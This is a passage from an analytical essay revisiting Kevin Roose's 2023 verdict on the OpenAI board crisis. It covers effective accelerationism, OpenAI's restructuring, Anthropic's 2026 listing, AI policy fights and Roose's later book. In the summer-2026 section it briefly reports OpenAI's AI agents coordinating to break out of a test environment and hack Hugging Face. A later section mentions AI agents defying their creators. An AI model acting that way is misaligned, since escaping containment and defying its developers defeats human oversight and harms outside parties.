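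The Times columnist Ezra Klein, who also wants faster growth, thought this style of politics would backfire. He described "reactionary futurism" as "accelerationist in affect but decelerationist in practice" because contempt for so much of society would turn people against growth (quoted in Fortune, 2023).

### How e/acc complicates the November column

Roose does not connect his two pieces. The November column never names e/acc, and the December article never mentions the firing. Together they show a problem with the column's division into two teams, because e/acc does not fit neatly into either.

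Effective accelerationism certainly favored capitalism. Mother Jones quotes Beff Jezos calling charity "a waste" and telling people to invest in inspiring startups instead. But the movement's members distrusted the biggest AI companies almost as much as they distrusted safety advocates. Verdon told Fridman that some of these companies' proposals could lead to regulatory capture, in which rules protect established firms from competition, and that talk of doom helped the companies achieve it. OpenAI had become the sort of company e/acc complained about. It kept its leading models closed and depended on Microsoft, and Altman had told the Senate that he wanted to work with the government. People in the movement had danced under a "Keep A.I. Open" banner two weeks before Altman's return, which made it an odd sort of victory for them.

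The column's view of open source fits effective accelerationism less well. In November Roose had treated the open-source movement as a relic of a more fearful era, but the people at the nightclub wanted open-source AI and felt very little fear. The philosopher Émile Torres explains their reasoning in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*: if one AGI turned out to be dangerous, the best defense would be a thousand good ones. Torres compares this to the National Rifle Association's claim about good guys with guns. The comparison has some basis, given the "Come and Take It" sign and Verdon's discussion of a "Second Amendment for AI" a year later in Reason's interview *Guillaume Verdon* (2024).

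In the column, Roose had conflated how fast to build AI with who should control it. E/acc agreed with the winners at OpenAI only about speed. Roose was right that open-source advocates wanted to keep AI out of corporate hands, but he wrongly assumed that they all wanted this out of fear, and his own reporting in December is good evidence against that assumption.

The last line of Roose's November column, about utopians in the driver's seat, would have suited e/acc's founders. Andreessen would reject the label. He writes "We are not Utopians" in his manifesto, though he also proposes driving intelligence and energy "to infinity".

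### Was the firing a fight between e/acc and EA?

*Billionaire ‘techno-optimist’ Marc Andreessen is tweeting up a storm about Sam Altman* (Lichtenberg, 2023) reported that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday after Altman's firing. Andreessen also shared a thread that told "doomer people" they had wasted their one shot with a ridiculous stunt. Beff Jezos replied in the same thread, accusing the doomers of infiltrating companies and advising his followers, "Make sure your board is e/acc-friendly rather than EA-inclined". A month later, The Free Press described the crisis as a contest between the two movements and announced that "the e/accs are in control".

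There is little evidence for this. E/acc supporters backed the winning side but did little to help it win. The Free Press admits that Altman did not call himself e/acc, and it relies on one unnamed source for its claim that almost all of the employees who threatened to quit were "of the e/acc mindset". Those employees' financial interests were enough to explain the threat, and the board had acted mainly because it distrusted Altman. Two directors had links to EA, but no one on the board represented e/acc, and Taylor and Summers were hardly e/acc candidates.

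Molly White, a critic of the technology industry, raises a different objection in Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation*. She argues that both movements assume a superpowerful AI is coming soon, which draws attention away from the harm AI already does through biased algorithms, hidden low-paid labor and the loss of artists' rights. She adds that both movements suit people who are getting rich. Her point about attention is good, and the column also left out critics of these present harms when it divided the debate into two teams. Her point about wealth is weaker, because an argument that suits billionaires can still be correct.

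Torres calls the quarrel between e/acc and EA a "family dispute". Torres compares e/acc with longtermism, the part of EA most concerned with the far future, and finds that supporters of both want a vast civilization spread through space and don't insist that its inhabitants be biological. On a five-foot map of ideologies, Torres puts e/acc and EA about an inch apart, and researchers who study AI's present harms three feet away. Shear, who briefly ran OpenAI during the crisis, is an example of the overlap. He called himself a "doomer" who was "basically e/acc" about everything except the attempt to build human-level AI.

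That exception matters a great deal, though, because two people can agree about colonizing galaxies and still want opposite laws on AI next year, and OpenAI's board had to make decisions about AI. Torres is right about the resemblance, but it is not much help to someone who has to decide whether to regulate.

Asparouhova defends accelerationism as an overdue corrective. She argues that inventors have usually championed their technology while outsiders worried about it, but many of the people building AI became frightened before it had done any demonstrable harm. She thinks this happened partly because the industry lost confidence after the public turned against it in 2016. In her view, e/acc restored technologists' ambition, even if it "may not offer the roadmap" they need.

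This explains why e/acc appealed to people who had nothing to do with AI, which Roose's interviews show only indirectly. It is much less useful for judging whether the fears were justified. Builders might be frightened because they have lost their nerve, or because they know how dangerous their work is. If the danger is extinction, they can't wait for proof of it before acting.

Roose did not pick a side. He ended the December article by describing a new era of "A.I. tribalism", in which "techno-priests" preach about a future that no one can know. He wrote that it was "hard to say" whether any of these movements would amount to more than people arguing on the internet.

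## From 2024 to 2026: how the argument has held up and what Roose says now

In his November 2023 column, Roose expected investors and executives to outweigh cautious directors at OpenAI, treated Anthropic as a leftover from a more fearful period, and wrote that the battle between the two visions of AI "appears to be over". The first claim has held up. The third seemed plausible in 2025 but now looks wrong.

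### What became of OpenAI's nonprofit

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that its nonprofit give up control of the company in exchange for shares, which went further than Roose had predicted. Former employees and Musk objected. In May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all.

The company completed a different restructuring that October. Its for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, and investors received ordinary shares with no cap on their returns. By OpenAI's figures, the nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, got about 26 percent of the company and Microsoft about 27 percent. Employees and other investors held the remaining 47 percent. The foundation also got a warrant that entitles it to more shares if the company's value rises far enough.

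The foundation kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its safety committee can stop the release of a model, and the attorneys general made OpenAI agree that directors would consider only the mission in decisions about safety and security. These formal powers are close to those the board had in 2023. But most of the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board, so they were largely supervising themselves.

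Roose predicted that the new directors would not use their power as the old ones had, and nothing in these terms makes it easier for them to do so. A board that wanted to fire Altman today would still have to worry about employees leaving and investors withholding money, and both groups now have more to lose. So his prediction looks sound, even though the formal veto he thought was gone still exists.

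Roose missed the role of the state. Two attorneys general got OpenAI to abandon a plan that its own directors had approved, which is more than anyone inside the company had managed. Their success may not last. One skeptic quoted in Fortune (2026) would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify the October 2025 agreement, should the structure make it hard to sell shares to the public at a good price. The skeptic added that Sam Altman "seems to be quite effective at getting what he wants."

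Musk's lawsuit, *Musk v. Altman*, also threatened the new structure by asking the court to undo the restructuring. He lost in 2026, and the October 2025 terms stand. This is only weak evidence that the nonprofit is really in charge, because Musk runs a competing AI business and a court can reject his claims without deciding whether the foundation supervises OpenAI well.

### Anthropic on the stock market

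Roose had listed Anthropic among the "last vestiges" of an era when people tried to protect AI from capitalism, but three years later Anthropic was one of the largest companies in the world.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, is dated 26 October. The company's shares began trading on Nasdaq on 19 November. They were issued at $83 and closed the first day at $97.17, up 17 percent, which valued the company at about $1.27 trillion, according to 钛媒体's *硅谷最昂贵的一场分手*, a Chinese account of the listing. Each of the seven co-founders ended the day with stock worth more than $20 billion.

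Anthropic is still a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose, according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026), is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no stock in the company, elects most of its directors.

Anthropic's founders also have power over the company Roose saw as a relic. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that a single special share gives the seven founders 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) counts five classes of common stock, only one of which is for sale. It also traces part of the design to The New York Times, which published Roose's column and where one family's special shares elect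 most of the board.

The trust is weaker than it first appears. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) read the filing closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concluded that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He expects the founders to run Anthropic more or less indefinitely, and the trust to take over only once enough of them have left. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

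Anthropic had planned for a conflict between trustees and owners from the start. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by people who had worked on the design, explains that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the arrangement without the trustees' consent. It calls this "a kind of failsafe", and the required majority was meant to grow as the technology became more powerful. Anthropic's designers had written this limit on the trustees' power into the rules months before OpenAI's board found out, in a weekend, that it could not govern against its staff and its funders.

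This record could be read as showing that Roose was wrong about Anthropic. A company founded by people who thought OpenAI was careless has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion of it, by Mowshowitz's count, and it took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of 2026. Axios wrote in June that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to discount the stock, but buyers on the first day paid well above the issue price. Caution may also have helped sales. According to a Wall Street Journal article carried by To Vima, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, built its brand on the idea that its approach is fundamentally safer than its rivals'.

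The other reading is that Anthropic survived by becoming the kind of company Roose said would win. Mowshowitz, who fears that AI could be catastrophic, found that the filing mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He says the core business plan is "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals without it. He also takes the filing to mean that Anthropic will not slow down unless the whole industry does.

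The second reading is more convincing about the financial pressure on Anthropic than about where it comes from. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders, so formally Anthropic answers to its shareholders less than most public companies do. But Mowshowitz puts its commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times the cash it has, so it has to keep earning or raising enormous sums whoever holds the votes. OpenAI's board lost in 2023 because the company depended on outside money. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves from being fired, but their company depends on outside money too.

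### The battle since 2023

For a while, Washington favored people who wanted faster AI development. On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's executive order on AI safety. The next month, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". That July, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which called for fewer rules and faster construction of data centers. The plan also encouraged open-source models, which effective accelerationists had demanded at their nightclub party.

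Effective accelerationism's supporters got many of the policies they wanted, but it is hard to say how much the movement contributed to them. The administration took advisers from venture capital, including Sriram Krishnan, who came from Andreessen's firm, and Andreessen had promoted the movement to a large audience. But technology companies had lobbied against regulation long before the movement began, and competition with China gave politicians a separate reason to hurry.

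They did not get everything they wanted, either. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December Trump tried to restrain the states by executive order. Dispatches' *AI and Its Discontents*, a hostile account, reports that by March 2026 he was embracing some regulation before the midterm elections. The plan gestured toward child safety and protecting communities from higher electricity prices, but its aim was still American "dominance", and it would still have overridden state laws.

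By then, the campaign against safety advocates was well funded. In August 2025, backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million to spend on candidates who favored light regulation. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. That October, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Guillaume Verdon had made much the same complaint about big AI companies in 2023.

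OpenAI also sent subpoenas to several nonprofits that had criticized it. One went to Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, who said a sheriff's deputy delivered it to his home and that it demanded his private messages about a California safety law. OpenAI said it wanted to know whether Musk was behind the critics. Safety advocates have had corporate money too. In early 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favor AI regulation. Opponents of the safety advocates would not have gone to this much trouble and expense if the advocates had really lost in 2023.

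In the summer of 2026, the argument returned to the AI companies. In July, more than 1,000 people signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", which warned of "a real risk" that AI development could accelerate beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the results. The signers included Amodei, several other Anthropic founders, and OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. The journalist Derek Thompson notes in *AI Safety Is Having a Moment* (2026) that Amodei had repeatedly urged a global pause and that Altman had said he supported plans to slow down. He also describes OpenAI's AI agents coordinating to break out of their test environment and hack the website Hugging Face.

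On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who specialized in training new models, resigned from Anthropic. He had moved there from OpenAI because of Anthropic's reputation for safety. Coxon wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving super intelligence and gambling with our lives". His post had more than 100 million views within a day, and dozens of politicians in the United States and elsewhere called for new safety rules. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!"

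Hubinger stayed at the company, as did nearly everyone else who shared the fear. Thompson's main complaint is that the people who write these warnings then go back to work and build more powerful AI. In 2023, more than 700 OpenAI employees were ready to leave to get their chief executive back, while Coxon resigned alone in protest. Roose's column explains this part of the story quite well, because people who believe in the leviathan can still work for Team Capitalism, which pays them in stock. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #195*, on the day Anthropic's shares began trading, that Coxon had since pledged to donate his. Protesters planned to gather at the company that day.

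The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, and Mowshowitz (2026) also covered the story in *AI #192*. Whatever the reasons, the company's managers could still remove safety staff, and there was no sign that safety staff had similar power over them.

The dispute has widened beyond the companies. On 12 November, nonprofits including Public Citizen sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026). The nonprofits rely partly on warnings from the companies' own leaders. WNYC's *Kevin Roose on a Year of A.I. Boom and Backlash* notes that opposition to data centers was a key issue in the midterm elections. People who object to a data center because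 of their electricity bill don't belong to either of Roose's teams, and hardly anyone took them into account in 2023.

Roose's phrase "appears to be over" was a fair description of the fight on OpenAI's board, where the people who wanted to stop the company lost and no one has repeated the attempt. But it was badly wrong about the wider conflict, which by late 2026 involved far more people than when he wrote, including governments.

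### Roose since the column

Roose kept reporting on the side he had declared beaten. In June 2024 he wrote in the Times about a group of current and former OpenAI employees who accused the company of recklessly racing to build AGI. Their most prominent member, Daniel Kokotajlo, had quit and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, even though this put at risk the equity that made up most of his family's wealth. The group wanted AI companies to stop using such agreements and to let employees raise concerns anonymously. The article fits the column's claim that commercial interests had taken over, but it also shows that their opponents were still active.

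Roose has since stated his own view of the technology more plainly. In March 2025 he argued in the Times that people should take the prospect of AGI seriously and that society was not preparing for it. He was judging how powerful AI would become, and he left open who should control it.

Roose has since left the newspaper. In September 2026 he and Casey Newton ended "Hard Fork" and announced "Machine Gods", a twice-weekly podcast about AI that they make with NPR through their own company. In *What was Hard Fork?*, Newton (2026) says they wanted to build something of their own and to cover AI in more depth. He says the show will also be on the radio from early 2027. Newton also discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic. Roose is now a contributing writer at The Atlantic, according to his website.

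Roose's book *The AGI Chronicles* came out on 6 October 2026 and became a bestseller. It draws on more than 150 interviews with insiders at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and on unpublished company documents. According to the publisher's description on NetGalley's *The AGI Chronicles* (2026) page, the book includes new reporting on Altman's firing and reinstatement, and scenes of "accelerationists" in shared hacker houses and "doomers" at safety summits competing for dominance. His two 2023 articles covered the same subjects, but the description doesn't show what he concludes about them in the book.

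An excerpt in The Atlantic about the feud between Altman and Amodei gives a better idea of his reporting. *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, by 龙, summarizes it in detail. Roose traces the split to 2017, when Brockman and Sutskever worked out a "Countries Plan" to raise money by auctioning rights to OpenAI's future AGI among governments. They reasoned that a state would eventually seize the technology anyway. Amodei was appalled and wrote to them that the plan would intensify an arms race. OpenAI told The Atlantic that it had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling AGI to any country.

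The excerpt also covers OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft. OpenAI's charter committed it to stop competing with a safer AGI project and help it instead. Amodei wanted to prevent Microsoft from vetoing an acquisition of OpenAI, which was the most likely way to keep that promise. Altman told him Microsoft would not agree. If this account is right, investors' money was already weakening OpenAI's safety commitments in 2019, which is better evidence for the column's argument than most of what Roose had in 2023. The excerpt also emphasizes personal distrust, which the column left out. Amodei thought Altman was a two-faced manipulator and kept a record of the times he believed Altman had misled him.

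This emphasis on personalities seems to run through Roose's recent work. VandeHei (2026), in *How to think about the AI gods*, summarizes Roose's view of three men, drawing on the book and interviews. Amodei compares himself with Leo Szilard, the physicist who helped start the atomic bomb project and later tried to restrain the bomb's use. Altman can sell anyone on anything and fully believes in making models bigger. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is a scientist in a race he did not want. The labels "survivalist", "seller" and "scientist" may be VandeHei's rather than Roose's. The three men would be hard to sort into Team Capitalism and Team Leviathan, since all of them run or ran companies that spend billions on AI and at least one of them is very afraid of it.

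The book's publicity is mostly about danger. CBS News' *Kevin Roose on AI*, published on 1 October, takes its headline from his remark that "We are faced with very intelligent, charming sociopaths" and introduces him amid reports of AI agents defying their creators. Here & Now's *In 'The AGI Chronicles,' Kevin Roose details the feuds* (2026) opens with the same public alarm. NPR's *Kevin Roose on the quasi-religious pursuit of artificial general intelligence* (2026) presents the book as a reminder that the executives behind AI have been arguing about the danger for at least a decade. On 20 November he discussed Anthropic's listing and the year's backlash with David Remnick on The New Yorker Radio Hour.

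Critics have received *The AGI Chronicles* well, with starred reviews in Publishers Weekly and Kirkus. Kirkus calls it a record of "the strangest decade in our history", but Kirkus is praising the storytelling there, not judging whether the capitalists won.

As far as is known, Roose has not directly repeated, revised or dropped his 2023 verdict. His attention has shifted from the two teams to the people who run the companies, but that is not a retraction. Someone can still think that AI belongs to the capitalists while believing that Altman and Amodei fell out over trust and that AI is more dangerous than it was.
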